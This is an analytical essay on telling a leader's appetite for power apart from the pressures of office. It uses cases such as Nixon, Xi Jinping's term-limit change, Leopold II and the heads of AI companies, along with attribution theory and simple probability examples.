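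James David Barber put more weight on temperament. In *The Presidential Character* (1972) he sorted presidents by how much energy they put into the job and whether they enjoyed it. He worried most about those who worked furiously but got little pleasure from it, because he thought they sought power to make up for something missing in themselves and would cling to a failing policy. He put Richard Nixon in this group before the Watergate scandal ended his presidency. The forecast was impressive, but it was only one case. Barber also had to judge from biographies whether a president enjoyed the job, and another reader of the same biographies could sort the presidents differently.

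Terry Moe thought both approaches missed the more regular pattern. In *The Politicized Presidency* (1985), he started from the gap between what voters expect and what a president can do. Voters hold the president responsible for the economy, wars and hurricanes, but the Constitution gives him modest powers and he inherits a huge bureaucracy he did not choose. Moe argued that any president will try to close the gap by appointing loyal people to the agencies and moving decisions into the White House. Nixon and Jimmy Carter fit this well. Both came in promising to leave more to their cabinets but ended up pulling control back.

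Moe and William Howell then explained, in *The Presidential Power of Unilateral Action* (1999), why presidents who try this often succeed. The Constitution is vague about the limits of their authority. A president can issue an order first and leave Congress and the courts to respond. If Congress passes a law to undo the order, he can veto it, and with all 100 senators voting he needs only 34 of them to sustain the veto. Most legislators also care more about their own districts than about the standing of Congress, so few will work hard to defend it. Judges can strike an order down, but they depend on the executive to carry out their rulings. Over time, power shifts towards the president even if no single president is unusually greedy for it.

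The two sides are partly answering different questions. Neustadt explains why some presidents get their way and others don't, and Moe explains why nearly all of them try. A clumsy president may want control as much as a skilful one but end up with less. Moe's argument is therefore more relevant to judging what a bid for power reveals about a president. It makes ordinary bids, such as filling an agency with loyalists, weaker evidence about the person. It weakens the evidence much less when the bid is extraordinary, such as refusing to leave after losing an election, because the office has pushed very few presidents to attempt that.

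In *Trajectory of Power* (2025), Howell and Moe still argue that the office gives every president reasons to seek power, but they no longer treat presidents as interchangeable. They trace what they call the strongman presidency to a conflict over the administrative state, the large body of agencies that regulate business and run social programmes. Democratic presidents mostly want those agencies to work, so they have some reason to respect the laws and procedures behind them. Republicans since Ronald Reagan have often wanted to cut the agencies back, could not get Congress to do it, and turned to theories that give the president full command of the executive branch. In this account, Donald Trump, backed by a populist movement, took this development much further.

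This complicates the question of whether another person in the same office would have done the same. A Democrat with Trump's legal powers would have had different supporters and different reasons to use those powers, while another Republican with the same supporters might have done some of what Trump did. Howell and Moe treat the coalition behind a president as part of his situation, which seems right, since a successor from the same party would inherit it. But primary voters also choose between personalities. If they prefer a candidate because he promises to ignore limits, they have selected him for a character that fits what his supporters want, and it becomes very hard to tell whether his character or his situation explains his actions.

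### Rulers who cannot safely leave

An American president who leaves office usually gets a pension and a library. Many rulers can expect worse, and this gives them a reason to stay that has little to do with enjoying power.

In *Introducing Archigos* (2009), Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza described their data set on the leaders of independent states, which then covered 1875 to 2004. It recorded how each leader left office and what happened to them within about a year. Fewer than one in ten of those who left by their country's normal rules suffered exile, prison or death, compared with roughly four in five of those removed by force.

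A simple calculation shows how such risks can outweigh character. Suppose two rulers both value a safe retirement at 10 and punishment at 0. One is tired of the job and values staying at 8, while the other loves it and values staying at 12. If either tries to hold on, he has a 30% chance of being overthrown and punished, so trying is worth 5.6 to the tired ruler and 8.4 to the ambitious one. Whether each steps down depends on how likely a successor is to punish him if he does.

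| Chance of punishment after stepping down | Value of stepping down | Tired ruler | Ambitious ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | Leaves | Leaves |
| 30% | 7.0 | Leaves | Stays |
| 50% | 5.0 | Stays | Stays |

Ambitious and tired rulers both leave office when leaving is safe and both stay when it is dangerous, so their decisions differ only in the middle row. If a dictator clings to office after several of his predecessors died in prison, an observer learns little from this about how much he enjoys power.

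But the Archigos percentages don't belong in the first column of that table. Most leaders who left office in the normal way did so in countries where it was safe, or because they had reason to think it would be safe for them. A dictator who gave up power tomorrow might face a much higher risk than one in ten. Rulers will also have noticed that a promise of safety can fail. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, and by 2012 he had a 50-year sentence for war crimes.

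A ruler may also have created the danger himself. If he has had opponents killed, he has good reason to fear their relatives, but a successor who had killed no one would have less reason to fear them. That fear can explain why he stays in office after twenty years, but it doesn't excuse the killings or explain why he first sought power.

Company chiefs can't plausibly use this explanation. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft offered him a job within days. A chief executive who leaves may lose influence, status and the chance to finish the work. These losses may hurt him badly, but how much they hurt depends on how much he values what the post gave him. His fear of them is therefore evidence about his motives in a way that fear of prison is not.

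### Xi Jinping and the term limit

On 11 March 2018, China's legislature voted by 2,958 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to remove the rule that limited the president to two consecutive terms. The size of the majority doesn't help us interpret the change, because delegates had good reason to vote yes whether they admired Xi Jinping or feared him.

Susan Shirk, in *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018), reads the end of China's presidential term limit as a return to personal rule. After Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues tried to prevent another Mao by introducing fixed terms, retirement ages and a more collective leadership. Xi had already weakened these arrangements before he ended the term limit. He had put himself at the head of many of the small groups that coordinate policy, encouraged a cult around his name, and promoted no obvious successor at the 2017 party congress.

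Other accounts focus on the people around Xi. Under his predecessor, Hu Jintao, top leaders ran their own parts of the state almost as private estates, corruption spread, and in 2012 the ambitious regional leader Bo Xilai fell in a scandal that involved a murder. Many senior officials may have concluded that the party needed a stronger centre to survive. If so, they gave Xi much of his power on purpose, and would have given it to someone else in the same post. Joseph Fewsmith goes further in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021). He doubts that Deng's rules ever bound the leadership as firmly as outsiders believed. On his account, each new leader has had to build his own network and break those of others to rule at all.

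The second reading explains Xi's early years better than it explains the removal of presidential term limits in 2018. Party elders who wanted a strong centre had reason to support a campaign against corruption and a smaller circle of decision makers. But they didn't need the same man to run that centre indefinitely, and those who hoped to succeed him had good reason not to want that. Xi's supporters said the change brought the presidency into line with his two more powerful posts, as head of the party and of its military commission, neither of which had a formal term limit. But the party could also have brought the posts into line by limiting all three.

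Fear of leaving office may also have played a part. During Xi's campaign against corruption, a court sentenced Zhou Yongkang, a retired member of the party's highest committee, to life in prison. Leaders of that rank had previously been able to expect a quiet old age. Xi had made retirement more dangerous for everyone at the top, including himself, and had made many enemies. He had created most of this pressure himself, but by 2018 it might have made a cautious man in his position want to stay as much as a domineering one would.

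Outsiders can't weigh these explanations precisely without a record of the private discussions, above all of who proposed the change and who argued against it. For now, it seems reasonable to attribute a good part of the early centralisation to what the elite wanted, and a larger share of the open-ended tenure to Xi.

### Why company chiefs court governments

A large AI company needs things that only governments can give, such as permits for data centres and for the power lines that feed them. Governments are also among its largest possible customers. Chip makers need licences to sell their best products abroad. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. Anyone in Jensen Huang's job as Nvidia's chief executive would have had to talk to the American president, whether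 or not they enjoyed it.

A company also has to consider what its rivals will gain if it doesn't court the government. Suppose two companies are competing for a contract worth $100 million, and courting the government costs $10 million in staff, donations and executives' time. If neither does it, each has an even chance, worth $50 million. A company that courts alone raises its chance to 80% and expects $70 million after costs, while its rival expects $20 million. If both court, each has an even chance again and expects $40 million after costs. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so both spend the money and end up worse off than if neither had.

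Chief executives have some reason to fear that the government will favour a rival. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal shows that a chief executive can say no to a government, though most would hesitate given the response. Later friendliness towards the government is also harder to interpret, because every chief executive in the industry has now seen the penalty for refusing.

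We learn more from what a leader asks for during a visit than from the visit itself. Any company would want faster permits, and its competitors could use them too. If he asks for a rule that only his own company can easily meet, or for a contract that shuts competitors out, he is using the visit to gain control over them. He may still be acting out of duty to shareholders, but fewer people in his position would have done the same.

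### One accord and six signatures

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). NDTV Profit reported that signing was voluntary and that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump described it as morally binding.

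The signers had wanted different things that month. Amodei had called for the industry to slow its most powerful models, while Mark Zuckerberg had implied that no general slowdown was necessary. Huang sells chips to most of the others. They all signed the same document on the same day, so we can't tell from their signatures who cares about safety, who wanted the president's goodwill, and who feared being seen as the only holdout.

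Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular chief executive is mainly interested in power, and that 99% of such people would sign, compared with 95% of everyone else. After the signature, the observer's estimate rises to just under 21%. If the observer had instead expected power-seekers to be slightly less willing to sign, the estimate would have fallen only slightly. A refusal would have been more informative, because the leader would have had to give something up. Steps taken after the ceremony, such as appointing an auditor with the right to publish criticism, would also be more informative than the signature.

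Anthropic and OpenAI had even less to lose than the others, because the accord mostly repeated a promise they had already made. Earlier in September, Amodei had promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman had said that OpenAI would do the same.

The same caution applies to the president. Two weeks before the signing, according to Axios, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The pressures of his office may explain his sudden interest in auditors better than a change of heart or a wish to have the industry's leaders gather round his desk. Joe Biden, a president of a very different temperament, obtained voluntary safety commitments in July 2023 from seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nvidia joined a second group that September. When the public is alarmed about a technology and Congress has not passed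 a law, most presidents would probably seek a voluntary promise, because they can get one quickly and take credit for it the same day.

### When the office changes the person

Other people's expectations, threats and rewards put pressure on whoever holds the office. Holding it might also change the person's character, so that someone who was modest on arrival becomes hungry for power. An observer who then describes the leader as arrogant is correct but mistakes the source of the arrogance.

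David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson gave this idea a medical form in *Hubris syndrome* (2009). They studied American presidents and British prime ministers over the previous hundred years and proposed a disorder that people acquire by holding power, especially after great success, over several years and with few constraints. They expected it to fade after the person left office. They listed 14 signs, most of which overlap with recognised personality disorders, chiefly narcissism. They considered five to be distinctive, including identifying oneself with the nation, speaking of oneself as "we", and feeling certain that history or God will approve. The diagnosis requires three of the 14 signs, including at least one of the five. They thought Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush met these criteria.

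The threshold is very low. If a biographer had a 20% chance of finding evidence for each sign in an ordinary, rather self-confident leader, and the signs were independent, that leader would have about a 47% chance of qualifying. Real signs tend to occur together, which would change the figure, but a test that might flag nearly half of normal politicians isn't much use for identifying abnormal ones.

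Owen and Davidson worked from the public record and did not examine the leaders. They had no raters who judged the evidence without knowing which leader it described, and no comparison group of people who had spent as long in demanding jobs without power. Owen had also led a party that campaigned against Thatcher. Neither of the standard psychiatric manuals lists hubris syndrome as a diagnosis.

The claim that it fades after a leader leaves office is the most interesting part, because fading would distinguish a change caused by the office from a trait the person had all along. But the claim is hard to test. A former prime minister has no army to deploy and no cabinet to overrule, so he may look humbler simply because he has fewer chances to be reckless. Lieberman asked his foremen the same questions while they were in charge and again after they were demoted, but nobody has done that with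 heads of government.

The idea may still be right, and an assessor can apply a simpler version of it without a diagnosis. He can compare how many senior people argued with the leader in meetings in the first year and in the tenth, and what happened to those who did. If the number fell while the leader's formal powers stayed the same, there are at least two explanations. The leader may have lost patience with critics, or his staff may have learned that agreeing with him helped their careers. Former colleagues who left at different times can often say which came first.

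## Compare leaders in the same position, and the same leader in different positions

Rivals, investors and the office they hold all push leaders towards power. An assessor can't tell from a list of these pressures how many people would have given in to them, so the assessor has to look at what other people did under the same pressures and what the same leader did in other positions.

In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley described three comparisons that can be used for this. He thought that ordinary people explain an act roughly as a scientist would, by checking what it varies with. "Consensus" is high if other people do the same thing in the same situation. "Distinctiveness" is high if the person does it in this situation but not in others. "Consistency" is high if the person does it whenever the situation comes up. McArthur (1972), who tested the model, quotes Kelley's main prediction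 that people look for a cause outside the person when all three are high.

Suppose a chief executive takes away her board's power to approve senior appointments. An assessor could ask whether earlier heads of the company did the same, whether she did it at the firm she ran before, and whether she keeps taking powers from the board in good years as well as bad ones.

| Do others in this post do it? | Does she do it in other posts? | Does it recur in this post? | Likely explanation |
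|---|---|---|---|
| Most do | No | Yes | The post |
| Few do | Yes | Yes | Her disposition |
| Most do | Yes | Yes | Either would have been enough |
| Few do | No | Yes | Something about her in this particular post |
| Either | Either | No | A passing event, such as a crisis or a quarrel |

The first two columns replace the counterfactual questions about other people and other posts with questions that records can partly answer. The third adds the possibility that neither she nor her post had much to do with what happened.

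Some bids for power, such as Xi Jinping's abolition of China's presidential term limit, happen only once, so an assessor can't check whether the leader repeats them. The assessor can look for similar acts instead. Xi, for example, had already put himself in charge of many policy groups.

A post may also have had very few holders. Suppose all three of a chief executive's predecessors took over senior appointments. If only half of the people who could have held the job would do that, three in a row would still do it 12.5% of the time. If 70% would, the figure rises to 34%. Three such predecessors are decent evidence that the pressure is common, but they can't show that it is irresistible.

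According to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*, people use consensus information less than the other two kinds, even though what others did in the same post is the most direct evidence of how strong the post's pressures are.

### Chief executives who change companies

Managers who move between companies make both comparisons possible, since each manager has worked in two places and each company has had other managers. Bertrand and Schoar (*Managing with Style*, 2003) used such moves to look for lasting personal habits among managers in American business. From data on large listed firms between 1969 and 1999, they kept the firms where at least one top executive had also worked at another firm in the data, spending at least three years at each. This left about 600 firms and slightly over 500 executives, 117 of whom had moved from one chief executive job to another.

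They first predicted each firm's decisions from its usual behaviour, the year and its finances. They then added the executives' identities and measured how much the predictions improved. On average, the share of the variation they could explain (the adjusted R²) rose by more than four percentage points.

Acquisitions come closest to power-seeking conduct, since a manager who buys other firms controls more people and money afterwards. Adding chief executives to the analysis raised the explained share of the variation in the number of acquisitions from 25% to 28%. Adding other executives raised it to 36%, mostly because of division heads and chief operating officers. An observer who attributes every takeover to the person at the top may therefore be overlooking the people one level down. Adding chief executives made no difference to the explained share of the variation in how much firms borrowed.

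Bertrand and Schoar did not claim that the executives caused these differences, because nobody assigns executives to firms at random. A board that wants to expand will look for someone with a record of buying companies. So a manager may make acquisitions at two firms because both boards hired him to make them.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, avoided this problem by studying chief executives who left for reasons outside the firm's control. If chief executives impose personal styles, a firm's policies should change more than usual after such a departure. The study found no unusual change after these departures, but it did find one after other departures, and the change was larger when the firm probably had more candidates to choose from. This suggests that personal style has some effect, but that boards anticipate it and choose a new chief executive who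 will bring the change they want.

*Managers with and without Style* also reports that managers did not carry their styles from one employer to the next, and that the usual statistical tests are unsuitable for detecting style. One reason to distrust these tests is that company policies drift slowly, so two periods of several years will often differ no matter who was in charge. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2011) had called an earlier version *Managers Who Lack Style*. The later title is fairer, since their results do not rule out a style that a board chooses on purpose.

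The dispute is not over. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, again followed managers between firms and found that who the manager was helped explain a firm's exposure to market-wide swings. But here too, managers and boards chose each other. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, offer a theory of why the effect might vary in size. In a complex business, managers give their limited attention to what they already know best, so small differences in expertise can lead to very different decisions. In a simpler one, they can spread their attention and make up for their weaknesses. If this is right, the person should matter more than usual at a complex business such as an AI company.

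None of these studies measured the wish for power, and they mostly concern managers hired by a board. Their main lesson for an assessor is to ask who chose the leader and for what purpose. If a board hired a chief executive to expand the company, the expansion is better evidence of the board's aims than of hers. That explanation doesn't apply to Mark Zuckerberg or Dario Amodei, because no board picked either of them from a list of candidates.

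### Leaders who die in office

Countries sometimes lose their leaders by chance too. In *Do Leaders Matter*, Jones and Olken (2005) collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They left out assassinations, since trouble in the country might have caused both the killing and a change in the economy. For 57 leaders who died of illness or in accidents, they could compare economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after it.

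The variance of changes in growth was 31% higher around these deaths than it normally is. From this, Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero, as one would expect if successors are better or worse by chance. In Mozambique, which had one of the sharpest turnarounds, income shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death.

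The effect came from the autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, but they had so few deaths to study that they might have missed one. Among the autocracies, they found strong effects in countries without political parties and none in countries with them.

The estimate of 1.5 points assumes that successors don't resemble the leaders they replace. If successive leaders are similar, replacing one with another changes little, even if leaders matter a great deal, and if they were identical, the test would detect no effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between one leader's quality and the next one's, the same data would imply an effect of about 2.1 points.

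Economic growth doesn't measure power-seeking either. Machel's successor may have wanted control just as much and had better policies. But autocracies with and without parties differ in how much discretion their leaders have, which is central to judging any bid for power. A leader's character has less effect on what happens when parties or a legislature can stop him. If an autocrat abolishes them, his character matters more from then on, so it may explain much more of his tenth year in office than of his first.

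### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State, in effect as his private property. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith use him in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011) to argue that whether rulers behave well or badly depends mainly on whose support they need.

In Belgium, Leopold had to work with a parliament and a growing electorate. During his reign, the country gave all adult men a vote (though some had two or three) and restricted child labour. In the Congo he needed only his officials and soldiers, and he rewarded officials for the rubber they brought in. To make people collect it, his men took hostages, burned villages and cut off hands. Some estimates put the death toll at ten million, but nobody had taken a census and historians dispute the figure.

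Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain the contrast by how many supporters a ruler needs. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend. If he depends on 1,000 people, he can give each of them $1 million and ignore everyone else. If he depends on five million, he can give each of them only $200, and he does better spending the money on schools and roads that they all use.

Kelley's comparisons suggest that Leopold's position was to blame for how he ran the Congo. He did not rule Belgium by terror, and others in similar positions in Africa behaved much as he did in the Congo. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), the historian Adam Hochschild describes forced labour and hostage-taking by rubber companies in nearby French territory.

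The same comparisons suggest that Leopold's acquisition of the Congo, by contrast, owed much more to the man himself. He had spent years looking for a colony, although most Belgian politicians had little interest in one, and few other constitutional monarchs tried anything similar.

Leopold's two positions differed in more than the number of supporters he needed. Many Europeans tolerated treatment of Africans that they would never have accepted for Belgians. Parliament passed the reforms in Belgium, so they don't show that Leopold had a gentler side. He may have wanted much the same power in both countries but faced effective limits only in Belgium.

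### What AI leaders said before they had companies

For the heads of AI companies, the best record of an earlier role is often what they said while in it. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander uses such statements to reject the theory that their warnings of catastrophe are a way to sell products or get governments to ban smaller competitors.

Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with other enthusiasts in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Elon Musk talked about "summoning the demon" in 2014, before he had an AI business. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asked governments to regulate it.

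Alexander also points to people in other positions who give the same warning. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. Yann LeCun, by contrast, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Alexander argues convincingly that the job can't be the main source of the belief, since many people without the job share the belief and at least one person with the job doesn't.

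His evidence is much less helpful in explaining why these men want to build the technology themselves. Someone who believes AI will decide the future and enjoys being in charge has more reason to start an AI company than someone who thinks AI will be a useful office tool. The belief also led Hinton to leave a company and Amodei to found one.

In Altman's case, ten months is a short gap. Emails released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that by May 2015 Altman was already suggesting to Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first. He may have fully believed his February warning while also forming an ambition to build it first himself.

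Amodei's record is more useful because it is longer. Alexander quotes a podcast from July 2017 in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said he hoped to get the organisations working on AI to cooperate. Amodei also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is Hedley's recollection of a dispute in which he took a side, but if it is accurate, two senior people at the same company responded very differently to the same competition.

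By the end of 2020, Amodei had left OpenAI to start a competitor. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that its leaders had not taken the dangers seriously enough, and he called the years since then "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. It is a poor experiment by the standards of Jones and Olken, because the people who joined Anthropic chose to leave OpenAI. Any difference between the companies could come from the people, the rules they adopted, or Anthropic's late start.

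Amodei's decisions at Anthropic offer a better comparison. He told the council that the company had delayed the first version of its Claude model by roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it did not want to start a race. In February 2026, with the race well under way, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. He held the same post both times and gave way when the pressure was greater, as we would expect if pressure from rivals explains much of his conduct. But waiting six months is easier than promising to stop indefinitely, and we have mainly his own word for why he waited.

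### Ambitious people in insecure positions

Comparisons between real leaders can't completely separate the person from the position, because the two usually change together. In a laboratory, researchers can measure people's motives first and then randomly assign them more or less secure positions.

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) compares leaders in five experiments. It measures "dominance motivation", the wish to have authority over others whether or not they grant it freely. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes the design. Some participants became leaders who could direct the other members of a group, evaluate them and decide whether they got money or course credit. About half of these leaders learned that they might lose their position during the session, and the rest that it was safe. A third set of participants worked in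 groups where everyone had equal authority.

Most leaders did what was good for the group. But leaders who were high in dominance motivation and whose position was insecure withheld valuable information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member, and kept a capable member from influencing the task. Leaders low in dominance motivation did not do this even when they might lose their position. Maner and Case conclude that unstable power may corrupt people more readily than absolute power.

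The selfish behaviour disappeared when the group was competing against a rival group. A later set of three experiments, *On keeping your enemies close*, found that dominance-minded leaders with insecure positions tried to stay near a group member who threatened their power, apparently to keep watch on that person. Again, they did this only when there was no rival group.

These findings are better evidence that motives and circumstances can combine in this way than of how often they do so among chief executives. The participants led a small group for one session, had little to lose, and could not build a network of loyal supporters. Their choices were also simple, whereas a chief executive who pushes out a talented deputy can nearly always give another reason for it.

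If the pattern holds, competition between companies could make a domineering boss treat his own staff better, because he needs their talent to win. The experiments measured only how leaders treated their own groups, so he might still seek more power over people outside the company.

The pattern also gives an unexpected argument for the special share that protects Anthropic's founders, because founders who can't easily lose their positions have less reason to fear an able colleague. The deaths that Jones and Olken studied suggest a counterargument, since a leader's character matters more when nobody can stop him. Both could be true, and the second is more worrying if the founders' judgment turns out to be bad.

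### Why "how much was the person?" may have no answer

When personal motives and circumstances strengthen each other, as they did in those experiments, the explanation can't be split into percentages, such as 70% ambition and 30% pressure. Invented figures for the chance that a leader grabs control show why.

| | No strong pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Not ambitious | 10% | 20% |
| Ambitious | 20% | 70% |

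An ambitious leader under pressure is 60 percentage points more likely to grab control than a leader with neither ambition nor pressure. How much of that difference we attribute to each factor depends on which one we add first. If we add pressure first, the chance rises from 10% to 20%, and adding ambition then raises it to 70%, so pressure accounts for 10 points and ambition for 50. If we add ambition first, ambition accounts for 10 points and pressure for 50. The facts are the same either way, and they give us no reason to prefer one order.

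One could average the two orders and give each factor 30 points, but this split is only a convention and would not justify a judge in calling the leader "half to blame".

The order matters because 40 extra points appear only when both ambition and pressure are present. If their effects simply added up, the two together would give 30%, and each would account for 10 points whichever came first.

An assessor can still estimate what would happen if one factor changed. Replacing the ambitious leader with an unambitious one under the same pressure would lower the chance from 70% to 20%, and so would keeping the leader and removing the pressure. A board can use either estimate without deciding how to divide the 60 points between ambition and pressure.

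Whether ambition or pressure seems to explain a leader's attempt to take control also depends on which leaders are compared. In an industry where every leader is under strong pressure but only some are ambitious, the ambitious ones might have a 70% chance of grabbing control and the others 20%, so ambition seems to explain the whole difference. If every leader is ambitious but only some are under pressure, the same gap could appear between those under pressure and the rest, and pressure would seem to explain it all. Percentages like Bertrand and Schoar's also reflect how much managers and firms happened to vary in one set of data, so they don't show how much of a particular manager's decision came from him.

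### Leaders who are alike because the same contests chose them

If most people who reach a high office then seek more power, the pressures of the office may be the reason, or the contest for it may have removed everyone who would have behaved differently. Even a short newspaper notice can begin this kind of filtering. The people who volunteered for the advertised prison study were more aggressive than other volunteers.

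A small advantage at each stage compounds quickly, even if nobody strongly prefers power-hungry candidates. Suppose that 5% of the people in a profession have a strong appetite for power, and that at each promotion they are twice as likely as their colleagues to try for the job and get it. The odds start at 1 to 19 and double each time. After three promotions they are 8 to 19, so about 30% of those who remain have the appetite. After five they are 32 to 19, or about 63%.

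Whether groups prefer such people seems to depend on the circumstances. Cheng et al. (2013) put strangers into groups and found that members could gain influence either by dominating the others or by earning their respect, though the others did not much like the dominant ones. Darwinian Business' *The Rise and Fall of the Dominant Leader* (2019) describes a study of student groups in which dominance stopped raising a member's status in the weeks after the groups formed, while respect for a member's skill kept raising it throughout the semester.

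Dominant people may regain their advantage in times of danger. PsyPost's *Highly dominant individuals are endorsed as leaders* (2023) describes an experiment with 1,026 people at the University of Illinois. Participants supported dominant leaders when the threat of conflict and disorder was high, but not when it was low. If voters and boards behave the same way, a threatening situation helps a domineering leader get chosen and then puts that leader under pressure.

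The way leaders are selected makes it harder to learn from their predecessors. If all five previous holders of a post took more control, perhaps anyone in that post would, or perhaps only the sort of person who wins it would. In the second case, a board could get different conduct by choosing its leaders differently.

To distinguish ambition from the pressure of circumstances, an assessor can look for people who reached the office without fighting for it. Harry Truman became president in April 1945 because Franklin Roosevelt died, and by most accounts he had not wanted to be vice president. In 1952 he ordered his government to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. This is some evidence that the presidency pushes even a reluctant holder towards bold claims of power, but it isn't strong, because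 Truman had fought several elections for other offices and won the presidency himself in 1948.

OpenAI came close to providing a similar test. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it gave the job to Emmett Shear, who had not campaigned for it and had said publicly that AI development should slow down. If he had stayed for two years, we could have seen whether the post changed what he did, but he held it for only about three days.

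Founders are selected differently. Nobody promotes them, but investors decide which of them get enough money to matter, and most companies fail. The founders we can observe are those who wanted to build something large and persuaded other people to fund it. Comparing Amodei with Altman and Musk therefore shows how much such founders differ from each other, but not what a cautious researcher with no wish to run a company would have done in their place.

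### When one leader could have replaced another

Fred Greenstein's 1967 essay helps decide which acts are worth this much effort. He separated two questions that people easily confuse when they ask whether a leader was replaceable. One is whether the outcome depended on the leader's act, and the other is whether the act depended on this particular leader.

Greenstein thought one person's act matters more when circumstances are delicately balanced, when the person has a central place in them, and when the person is unusually skilled. For example, a chief executive's refusal to sign a voluntary accord may change nothing if five others have already signed, but it could matter a great deal if the others had agreed to sign only on condition that everyone did.

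On the second question, he expected people to differ more when a situation is new, complicated or full of contradictory signals, because they have to rely on their own ideas. They also differ more when none of the options carries a heavy penalty, and when the people around them have no settled view of what the leader ought to do. Demanding tasks leave more room for personal differences than routine ones. There is also more room in the less central features of an act, such as how eagerly someone does what everyone in the post has to do.

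Tyler Cowen wants any theory about the heads of AI companies to explain their purchases of computing power. Those purchases are weak evidence of character by most of these tests, because all the leading companies make them, investors and staff expect them, and a company that stopped would soon fall behind.

Decisions about who will govern an AI company reveal more about a leader's character. There were few precedents for combining a founders' company with an independent trust, and the law allowed many other arrangements. Anyone assessing Amodei's character should therefore spend more time on the terms of the founders' share than on the size of Anthropic's chip orders.

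## Weigh costly acts and stated reasons, and estimate the odds

Any chief executive can easily say he wants power only to keep the world safe, and one who craves power has at least as much reason to say so as one who doesn't. Stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of motive. A costly act helps an observer tell two motives apart because a leader with one motive would sacrifice much more by doing it than a leader with the other.

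The likelihood ratio measures how much an act reveals. It is the probability of the act under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If 95% of ambitious leaders and 95% of all others would declare their devotion to humanity, the ratio is 1 and the declaration is not evidence either way. If 10% of ambitious leaders would give up a post and 40% of others would, the ratio is 0.25, and a leader who gives it up is probably not ambitious. Even an act that costs billions can have a ratio close to 1, if ambitious leaders and others are about equally likely to do it.

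### How a state can show that it only wants security

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this problem among states, which often arm because they can't tell whether a rival is frightened or greedy. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

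An invented example shows why the size of the risk matters. A country is thinking of cutting its army without waiting for its rival. There is a 60% chance that the rival will cut its own army in response and a 40% chance that it will take advantage. Ending the arms race is worth 10 to a country that wants only security. It is worth 4 to a country that hopes to expand, because that country would save money but lose its chance of conquest. The table gives the average value of making the cut.

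| Loss if the rival takes advantage | Country that wants security | Country that wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2, so it cuts | 1.6, so it cuts |
| 8 | 2.8, so it cuts | −0.8, so it doesn't |
| 20 | −2.0, so it doesn't | −5.6, so it doesn't |

Both countries would make the small cut and neither would make the huge one, so only a cut that risks a loss of between 6 and 15 distinguishes them. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million men and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, whatever the West did. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

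The method fails if a greedy country can accept the rival's concession and then reverse its own. If it expects to gain 12 that way, the cut in the middle row is worth 4 to it on average, so it will cut too. An assessor should therefore give more weight to concessions that are hard to reverse.

Rewarding good behaviour can also make that behaviour less informative. In the model of *Trust, Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a state that readily returns every friendly act gives hostile states a strong reason to act friendly, so friendliness reveals less about them. Similarly, if politicians and customers applaud every safety pledge from an AI company, they may get more pledges, some of them from leaders who care only about the applause.

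### When to look

Leaders with different motives behave most alike when the pressure on them is strong. Suppose that with a rival two months behind, 95% of ambitious chief executives and 90% of others would keep racing. The ambitious ones are then only about 1.06 times as likely to race. If the rival falls two years behind, perhaps 80% of the ambitious ones would still race but only 30% of the others, which raises the ratio to about 2.7. Offering a binding limit on every company also helps distinguish the two groups, because a leader who raced out of fear no longer needs to.

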